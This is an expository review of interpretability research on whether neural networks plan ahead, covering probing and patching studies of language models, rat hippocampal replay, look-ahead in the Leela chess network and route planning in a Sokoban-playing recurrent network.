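Stories about animals are a good test of whether a model represents a future choice, because a model can introduce an animal without any preparation. Dong and colleagues gave models of about seven or eight billion parameters the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Before the model wrote anything, a probe had to predict which of four animals it would choose. The probes beat random guessing, including on a different collection of stories, and did better on larger models within a family.

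The probes predicted response length better than the models themselves did. When asked to estimate in advance how many tokens their answers would take, models without chat training gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Dong and colleagues infer that the models hold more planning information than they can report. But the length of an answer is often predictable from the prompt alone. A question about why oceans matter usually gets a long answer, and a maths problem with many quantities needs many steps. Probes that beat random guesses may be relying on such features of the prompt, so a fairer comparison would be with a predictor given only the prompt's text.

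Dong and colleagues also tested the animal probe throughout the response. Its accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered before the animal appeared. They interpret this as the model outlining its response, then attending to local wording, then finishing the plan. But they trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip might only mean that the model represents the same information differently once it starts writing. The recovery might come from clues in the text so far. They say further investigation is needed to determine whether these representations influence the output.

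Hanna and Ameisen investigated whether models use the represented animals. They first repeated the probing with 1,000 story openings, keeping those that led to one of the four most common animals. This reproduced the original finding in Llama-3 8B, a model that Dong and colleagues had also used. The probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first.

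Then they tested whether the model used what the probe had read:

1. They paired each prompt with another one that had led the model to a different animal.
2. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced its activations at the last token, in every layer, with those from the second.
3. They let the model write its sentence and checked which animal appeared.

If the activations at that token held the model's choice, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and the original animal usually didn't change. The sentences didn't seem to prepare for the animal either. For example, one story continued with "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

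This is strong evidence that the activations at the last token don't determine the animal by themselves. It is weaker evidence that the model had no plan, because a choice stored at several positions could survive replacing the activations at one of them. The intervention also worked better on Llama-3 8B, the only one of the models from the original study, than on the others. Still, the model seems able to determine the animal from the rest of the prompt, as expected if it chose the animal only when it had to name it.

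### Measuring shared information instead

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid the trouble with probes by measuring mutual information. This is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if *A* and *B* are independent. Activations contain too many numbers for anyone to estimate these probabilities directly, so the team trained another network to compress each block of activations into one code from a fixed list, and counted how often the codes occurred together. *A* was the code for the activations the model computed while reading the prompt. *B* was the code for the last-layer activations from which it picked some later token.

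They trained small models from scratch, some on sentences from an artificial grammar and others on finding paths through a graph. In the grammar task, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. The shorter path-finding puzzles have four-node solutions, such as 1, 11, 8, 2, where 1 is always the start and 2 is always the goal. In these puzzles, however, the activations from the prompt shared more information with the choice of the third node than with the choice of the second. They note that this resembles working backwards from the goal.

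They also looked for signs that the models considered alternatives. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When a model had given one correct path, they measured how much information its earlier activations shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. In models with ordinary training, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on the shorter puzzles. On the longer puzzles, which those models solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

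Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They are right not to, because the graph in the prompt determines which paths are correct, so the early activations and the later choices could share information just because both depend on the graph. The comparison with the decoy is more informative, since storing the prompt should not by itself favour one path over the other. But a model might mark every node that leads to the goal as a step towards finding its own route. It would then represent the second path without comparing it with the first. The compression also brings back a version of the old problem, because the result depends partly on what the second network keeps.

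### Replay in the rat hippocampus

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about rats. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as though it were running along a route. Researchers call these sequences replay, and they can decode the route if they know which spot each cell corresponds to.

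Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals*, recorded place cells in rats that had to return to a remembered food location in an open arena. Before a rat set off, sequences of place-cell activity tended to run from its current position to the goal, and they predicted the path it was about to take. This was true even for new combinations of start and goal, so the sequences can't all have been repeats of earlier journeys, and they look a lot like planning.

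Gillespie and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather than a Plan for Subsequent Choice*. The rewarded location in their maze changed over time, which helped to separate where a rat had found food from where it would go next. Replay before a choice had no particular connection with the place the rat then chose. It favoured places where the rat had found rewards before and places it hadn't visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that replay helps to store memories and doesn't directly guide the next choice.

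The two results don't directly contradict each other. In the open arena, the goal was also a place where the rat had been rewarded, so an animal that tends to replay rewarded places would produce many sequences leading there. That tendency explains why the sequences led to the goal better than it explains why they matched the path the rat took. Gillespie and colleagues' result doesn't rule out deliberation, because a rat that compares several options should replay some that it later rejects. But the result does make it risky to assume that an animal is about to follow a decoded route, even when the decoding is accurate.

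### Computing something now for later use

Language models offer a test that rats don't, since researchers can change how they are trained. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wanted to know why activations contain information about later tokens in the first place. They distinguish two possibilities:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something at one position that is useless there but will help at a later one.
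- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help later as well.

A probe can't distinguish these, but training can. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. Let *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* be the loss at position *j*. The activations at position *i* feed into the predictions at later positions through attention, so training adjusts the computation at *i* to improve those predictions too. If *θ<sub>i</sub>* stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, the training signal is

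Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j* ≥ *i*</sub> ∇<sub>*θ<sub>i</sub>*</sub> *ℓ<sub>j</sub>*.

Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training drops every term in which *j* is greater than *i*. The model can still read its earlier activations, but training doesn't reward computing something there that only later positions need. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one must benefit from pre-caching. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss the myopia gap.

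The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x<sub>n</sub>*. Usually it just has to repeat that number, but with probability *p* it must instead add up sin(10*x*) for the ten preceding numbers. Computing sin(10*x<sub>n</sub>*) at position *n* doesn't help with the output at that position, but it saves a lot of work later. With *p* = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero. Even with *p* = 0.01, when a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10.

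A linear probe recovered the sine from the ordinary model's activations after one layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because Wu and colleagues had chosen a function that has practically no linear relationship with its input.

Multiplication gave a similar result. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. Padding five-digit numbers with extra zeros improved the accuracy of ordinary models, apparently because they used the extra positions to calculate. With the same padding, myopic models' accuracy on five-digit by five-digit problems fell from 39% to 5%.

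In natural language the gap was much smaller. The team trained versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. So a model that never computed anything purely for later use still got about 94% of the benefit of context. For GPT-2, breadcrumbs explain most of what a probe would find. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic models widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that larger models do some planning that small ones don't.

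Even the largest of these models is very small compared with those in use in 2026, and 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation. Much of training now also rewards a model for the outcome of a long text it wrote itself, and Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this puts more pressure on a model to plan than predicting the next token of someone else's text does.

Pre-caching also differs from planning. A stored sine is an intermediate result, and nothing the model outputs before using it is meant to lead to it. A breadcrumb, however, can be part of a plan. When a model represents "accountant" in order to write "an", the representation helps with the next token, so myopic training would encourage it too. Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition requires the representation to influence the words before the goal. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence against computation that is useful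 only later, but not against planning in their sense.

### How interventions mislead

Patching and steering address what probes leave open, but a changed output is easy to misread.

One problem is the strength of the interventions. To make models switch rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of the old rhyme's features by −3 and those of the new rhyme's by 7, values they found by trial and error. The network may never produce such activations on its own, so its response shows what the features can do, but not necessarily what they normally do. In another experiment, they multiplied the features that signal the approaching end of a line by five. Most of the models then rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Setting a feature to zero is usually better evidence of its normal role, since it only removes activation that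 was already there.

Experiments that remove something from a model can mislead even when the output is fluent, a problem that Nainani and colleagues' rule about nonsense does not address. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features that mark the end of a couplet's first line, using only couplets that the models had previously rhymed. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20% of the new couplets rhymed, though the lines still read well. According to their analysis, these features help the model find the first line's last word when it needs something to rhyme with. A model that improvised every rhyme would also need to find that word, so the drop in rhyming does not show that the intervention deleted a planned rhyme.

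The effects of an intervention also need to be compared with those of a random change. For the choice between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions on randomly selected features that were active at the same position. Amplifying these didn't improve the models' choices, which makes it much more credible that the features for words like "accountant" were responsible. In the animal experiment, patching changed the animal to something else more often than it produced the animal from the other prompt. Counting every change as a success would have made the effect look larger, but some of those changes may have come from the disturbance alone. A useful baseline would be to patch in activations from a different story that had led to the *same* animal and measure how often the animal changed anyway.

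The hardest mistake to spot is changing the input cue while believing that one has changed a plan. For example, patching "fright" can redirect a model that only improvises. Hanna and Ameisen's rhyme steering could be an example of this mistake. They intervened at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But they also found that the models read from that position again near the end of the second line, so the steering may have changed only the information read there. To tell the difference, a researcher can intervene at the line break instead, as Ma and Rui do, or check whether the words before the rhyme change to suit the new ending.

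## Does a chess network look ahead?

Rhyming experiments are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance where a language model would represent a plan for the line. The likely location is easier to guess in chess, because every future move has a landing square and Leela Chess Zero's network has separate activations for each square of the board. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues intervened on the activations for the landing squares of future moves and found good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions.

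### A chess engine without its search

Leela normally uses a neural network to identify promising moves and a separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, to explore where they lead. Jenner and colleagues turned the search off and studied only the policy network, which picks a move in a single pass. This network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. A bot that plays directly from a slightly smaller Leela network has achieved ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

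The network was trained to predict, for each position, the share of visits that a tree search had given to each move. If the network looks ahead, it presumably learned to do so because this helps it predict the result of a search that it can't run.

The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, except that attention can carry information between any two squares. It scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents future moves at the squares those moves involve.

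### Choosing the puzzles

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both players. (The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second.) They then filtered the puzzles using a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters:

1. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, since a puzzle like that might not need look-ahead.
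2. They discarded it if Leela gave less than 50% to any of the solver's moves. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, there is less reason to expect it to represent the right line.
3. They discarded it if the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply, because the third move is only predictable if the second one is.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each board. The team generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's evaluation of that move. They wanted small changes that matter because of their consequences later in the line.

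### What patching shows

The team's main example is a puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can checkmate on h4. Black must capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file in front of the black king. Without the rook move, White would simply have lost a knight.

The altered board differs from the original at h6, which lies between the rook's landing square and the king. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, at different depths in the network. In an early layer, the most important square was h6. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight is about to land. We would expect this if Leela works out that the rook move is good and then uses that to choose the knight move.

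The same pattern held on average across all the puzzles. The team measured each effect as a change in the log odds of the correct first move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela assigns to that move. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%.

The comparison excluded the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching the most influential remaining square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. This baseline is demanding because it uses the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle.

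### How the information reaches the first move

If Leela uses the rook move to choose the knight move, some part of the network has to carry information from h4 to g6. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. When the team patched the heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

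In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move then fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Deleting the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

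That is a striking result for one of roughly 1.5 million attention weights. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must also use the information in other ways or solve many of the puzzles differently.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network computes what the third move would achieve. They found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might help determine what the rook could attack from its new square. The team blocked these heads from carrying information out of that square, but kept their connection between it and the square the rook came from. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. In 60% of these, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a randomly chosen square, had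 little effect.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The remaining evidence comes from a probe that predicts where the third move will land. The researchers tell the probe where the first move lands, *t*<sub>1</sub>, and it gives every square *y* a score:

score(*y*) = (*Uh<sub>y</sub>*) · (*Vh*<sub>*t*<sub>1</sub></sub>)

Here *h<sub>y</sub>* stands for the activations at square *y*, and *U* and *V* are learned tables of weights. The formula is modeled on how an attention head computes which squares to connect. On puzzles it wasn't trained on, the probe identified the correct landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right only 15% of the time.

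The random copy shows that the probe can't find the answer by itself, but not that the trained network represents a future move. A trained network surely represents many facts about the current position, such as which squares near the enemy king are poorly defended, and the probe could use these facts to predict the third move, which often lands on such a square. A stricter baseline would give a probe those facts and the first move, but no activations from Leela, and measure how often it predicted the third move correctly.

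The interventions therefore matter more than the probe's 92% accuracy. They show that Leela uses information stored on the third move's square, and the probe makes it more plausible that this information is about the third move.

### How far the conclusion extends

The filtering limits what the results can show about chess in general. Jenner and colleagues say they aren't claiming that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their experiments show that it can do so in puzzles chosen because they seemed likely to require it. The 92% figure also applies only to lines where the opponent has an obvious reply. If Black had three reasonable replies, there might be no single third move for the probe to find.

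The filter doesn't make the argument circular, because the team chose puzzles and altered boards from the two networks' outputs and didn't adjust the thresholds to improve the results from Leela's internals. A puzzle that the weak network fails may still be solvable without look-ahead, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned many more rules of thumb. The case for look-ahead depends on what happens when researchers interfere with Leela's activations.

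The filter also favours sacrifices like the knight move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. When the two squares differ, most of the effects are weaker, and the result for L12H12 reverses. Deleting its other 4,095 weights then does more damage than deleting the one between the first and third moves. So that head may be part of a mechanism for sacrifices rather than for look-ahead in general.

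### Why does the opponent's move seem to matter so little?

In the puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's moves, patching that square has little effect. This is odd, because a player who looks ahead to the rook move must assume that Black will take the knight.

Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest two possible explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs little computation to find it. Or the experiment, which looks for a fall in the log odds of White's first move, may be badly suited to detecting that computation. If patching keeps Leela from accounting for Black's best reply, White's first move will look no worse, and may even look better, so its log odds won't fall.

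Later work by Cruz suggests that patching misses some of the information in Leela. Probes found the landing squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, even though patching those squares had no strong direct effect. They predicted the opponent's second reply less accurately than the solver's move after it. Leela seems to have information about the replies, but nobody has shown how it uses that information.

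### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz also tested how far ahead the network looks, using the same version of Leela. The longest lines had seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move in most puzzle types. The effects were small for the seventh move, and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the network's limit.

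The results varied a lot with the pattern of squares. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the solver then moved elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that didn't. In puzzles where the first three moves landed on three different squares, no single head mattered much more than the others.

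However, when a similar pattern of squares appeared at the third, fourth and fifth moves, L12H12 could also carry information back from the fifth move's square. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances instead of learning a separate one for each.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, also looked for a connection between the length of a line and the depth at which a network processes it. The study used Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a rating the user chooses. Raising the rating shifted the important computation into deeper layers, but the shift was no clearer for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one. This is weak evidence against look-ahead, because the study measured how computation moves as the skill setting changes, not whether the network represents later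 moves.

Jenner and colleagues left open whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz tried to test this with puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, with none of the important squares shared. Only about 600 of four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in either of the two lines, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. So Leela seems to represent a continuation for each candidate move.

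This is evidence that Leela looks ahead along two lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves have to add up to one, so if patching makes B look worse, A's probability rises even if the network evaluated the two lines separately. Cruz found that L12H12 carried information back along each line but not from one line to the other.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a stronger Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, only 7% of the features in either set were in both. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2%.

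They describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. But a network that scores each move from its own pair of squares should show some separation whether or not it looks ahead. There is now reasonable evidence that Leela's networks generate several courses of action, but the only comparison anyone has clearly shown is the final one between the moves' scores.

### Is it look-ahead or pattern recognition?

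Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. In the knight puzzle, for example, White's rook can move to h4 before the knight moves, so the activations at h4 might represent a fact about the present board, that a rook can reach the enemy king's file. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice tends to work in such positions without representing a sequence of moves.

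Lin and colleagues traced how BT4 processes a checkmate in two with the same knight sacrifice and rook move. They found features for the h7 pawn's control of g6, where it will capture, and a group of features for a rook attack at h4. Other features carried information from h4 back to g6. These findings agree with Jenner and colleagues' account and fill in some of the steps, using a different network and method. However, this is a single example, and "rook attack at h4" could describe a future move or a present threat.

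Sensitivity to later consequences doesn't by itself show that a chess network looks ahead. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. In one puzzle, it found a rook sacrifice that forces checkmate in three. By removing pieces one at a time, they found that its confidence in the sacrifice depended on the queen that gives the later checks, and on the bishop and pawn that stop the king from escaping. Its confidence would depend on those pieces whether it looked ahead or recognised the whole arrangement as a typical mating attack.

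The same team found that learning to choose good moves doesn't always teach a network to consider distant consequences. In a path-finding task, a single wall further along one of two corridors determined which first step was right. A model trained only on first steps ignored the wall when it was more than two cells away. With equal training, a model trained to draw the whole route used the wall when it was up to twelve cells away. So we can't infer that Leela looks ahead just because doing so would help it.

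The best evidence against a purely pattern-based explanation is the experiment with the piece heads. Leela's confidence in its first move depends on information about what a particular piece could do *from a square it hasn't reached yet*, in lines that continue beyond that move. L12H12's similar role at different points in a line also counts against a large collection of unrelated patterns. Neither result shows that the network works through the moves in order. They do support the more modest claim that it represents a later move and uses that to choose the present one, which is all that look-ahead requires. (Whether look-ahead along one line is enough for planning is a separate question.)

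### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solves. This excluded puzzles in which Leela finds the winning move at an intermediate layer but then plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. To find them, they adapted the logit lens, which shows what the network would output if its later layers contributed nothing.

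Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, the team found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 that it forgets. The winning line ends in checkmate in nearly half of the forgotten puzzles.

The researchers then repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. Deleting the single weight in L12H12 reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, as before. The probe's best accuracy was 79%, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. So the look-ahead mechanism was still working, though perhaps a little less strongly.

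Leela's moves on the forgotten puzzles show a preference for safe play. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead of the winning one. To test whether this preference caused the failures, the team steered the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This produced the 71.7% recovery rate among forgotten puzzles. With the same steering on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

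The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that *no* layer had solved, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. Making Leela more aggressive would help with many puzzles anyway, since the winning move is often a sacrifice. The recovery rate is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it probably overstates how many of them come from the network overriding a solution it had already found.

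Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4. In a position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the winning queen move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When they suppressed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no role in the checkmate, the queen move's probability rose to 90.6%. They attribute the initial low probability to the network giving too much weight to its defences.

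To test whether the network's behaviour could be explained by training that rewards caution, Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training objective would have favoured that move if these positions had come up in training.

The preference may still be useful in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that used the output of different layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version without the last layer was rated 1670. That layer must do much more than add caution, but removing it is clearly a poor way to fix the forgotten puzzles.

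Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found a related trade-off in BT4. When the network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. Further training on puzzles alone made it better at solving them but reduced its playing strength by roughly 260 rating points. Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles, so that evidence is a poor guide to how much look-ahead contributes to the network's play as a whole.

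### What this means for an internal criterion

An internal criterion has to specify how much influence a represented future must have. In one forgotten puzzle, Leela gave the correct first move a probability of 5.8%. Deleting the weight that carries information back from the third move reduced this to 1.0%. The later move affected how the network scored the first one, but Leela would not have played the correct move in either case.

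Leela looked ahead in this puzzle if the criterion requires only that the representation affect the move probabilities, but not if the representation must determine the move. The weaker requirement seems better for deciding whether look-ahead took place, because a person who sees a winning sacrifice and then loses their nerve has still looked ahead. Under this requirement, a wrong answer is not good evidence that a network can't look ahead, since the network may have found the right answer internally.

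The weaker requirement is less useful for predicting what a system will do. The original experiments missed Leela's bias toward safety because they included only puzzles where look-ahead won.

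## Does a Sokoban network form and follow plans?

The longest chess lines that Cruz tested had seven moves. A typical Sokoban solution takes about thirty steps, and one careless push near the start can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a network that plays Sokoban well is a good place to look for longer plans. Researchers have studied one such network in enough detail to read its routes, change them, and describe much of the process that builds them.

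### Why Sokoban demands foresight

The player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Stepping into a box moves it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner stays there permanently, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the player from reaching everything behind it.

In the standard training levels, the playable area is 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The network receives 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, and a small penalty for every step. The points for individual boxes can reward a bad move. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, even if that box then blocks the way to the other three.

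### The behavioural case

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a family of networks called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Their training was model-free, meaning that they learned which moves to make from their scores, without being given the rules of the game or a procedure for simulating future moves.

The version that most later work examines has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. It keeps its numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue an earlier computation. It has about 1.3 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of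 2026.

Guez and colleagues looked for three kinds of behaviour that they would expect from a planner:

- **Generalisation.** The network solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen before. Three architectures with built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%. With seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5%.
- **Learning from little data.** When the network trained on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller DRC network, the gap was 33.5 points.
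- **Use of extra time.** The team made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On levels of medium difficulty, this improved its performance by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure didn't benefit.

Guez and colleagues preferred to treat planning as a property of behaviour and deliberately left the mechanism open. They asked whether a definition that requires explicit simulation should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

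The gain from extra time is some evidence of planning, but rules of thumb could also produce it. Detailed information in a DRC network travels across the board roughly one square per layer, so extra ticks would let such rules use information about distant walls and boxes.

### Reading routes from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC network and probed each square for the direction of the next push off it and of the player's next step onto it. Because "never" is the correct answer for most squares, they calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers (the four directions and "never") and averaged them. The table gives the averages for the network's second layer and for the baseline probes, which received only the picture of the board.

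| What the probe receives | Box pushes | Player's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Activations at the square and its neighbours | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Picture of the square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Picture of the square and its neighbours | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Adding the neighbouring squares barely improves the probes on the network's activations, but it doubles the baseline scores. This suggests that the network stores each part of a route at the corresponding square.

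The baseline shows that the probes aren't computing the routes from the local picture. But as with the chess probe, the activations could contain other facts that happen to predict the routes, such as which squares lie between a box and a target.

The network doesn't seem to store its future moves as a timed list. Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only a little better than probes trained on the picture. The researchers could, however, decode a set of arrows on the board well.

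Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a DRC network with eight times as much training. They used hard levels that an earlier DRC network had failed to solve in ten attempts. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of the pushes fifty steps before they happened, which is long enough to cover the whole solution of many levels.

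### Changing the route

If the arrows are a plan that the network follows, changing them should change what it does. Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which one box could be pushed along a short or a long route to its target. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. When the arrows are unchanged, the network takes the short option.

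To steer the network toward the long route, the team added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at every square of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the first square of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, the team repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

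| Layer | Player's path: probe (%) | Player's path: random (%) | Box's path: probe (%) | Box's path: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random baselines were surprisingly high and varied a lot. For the player's path, their standard deviations were 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite often. Disturbing the activations along the short route may be enough to make the network avoid it. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's directions worked four times out of five and random directions almost never did.

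In the interventions, the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network had to find the rest. When they left out the "never" marks on the short route, the interventions succeeded less often, especially for the player's path. The network's choice of where to walk therefore seems to depend heavily on which squares it has ruled out.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) object that most of these handcrafted levels don't require long-term planning. They tested their own interventions on 24,000 data points from hard levels, using a more precise method. With *p* as the probe's weights for a direction, they made the smallest change to the activations *h* that raises the probe's score, *p* · *h*, to a chosen value *α*:

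*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *α* − *p* · *h*) *p* / ‖*p*‖².

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. This changed the direction of a box push as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have trapped the box. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. By this more generous measure, the success rate was 82.5%.

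Changing the player's arrows during ordinary play worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the generous measure. Bush and colleagues found success rates of 90 to 99%, but they used handcrafted levels in which the player walks to the boxes before pushing anything. In ordinary play, the player is often pushing a box, and the plan for the box then determines where the player goes.

### Does the plan improve with time?

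Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its arrows after each tick. On average across 1,000 levels, the arrows became steadily better predictions of the network's later behavior. The benefit that Guez and colleagues observed therefore comes with a visible change in the represented plan.

The team also designed levels that become unsolvable if the player takes the easiest target first. The player starts next to a box that it can immediately push onto a target, but doing so blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at the far end. If the network searches backward from the far end, longer corridors should need more time. The number of extra steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels did rise with corridor length, from none at length 2 to one at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length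 14.

This result is evidence of search, but a network that used a simpler rule, such as never blocking a corridor with an unfilled target inside, would produce the same pattern if information moved through it slowly. The decoded arrows make search more plausible. In the examples Bush and colleagues inspected, the route grew backward from the end of the corridor until it reached the entrance, and the network then changed its first push.

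Outside experiments, nobody makes the network wait. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it often makes time for itself by pacing. The player walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step costs points. The team recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels and found several signs that most of them serve to improve the plan:

- Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete.
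- On hard levels, the decoded plan has an F1 score of 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. It then improves by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops.
- Making the network stand still for six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early loops.
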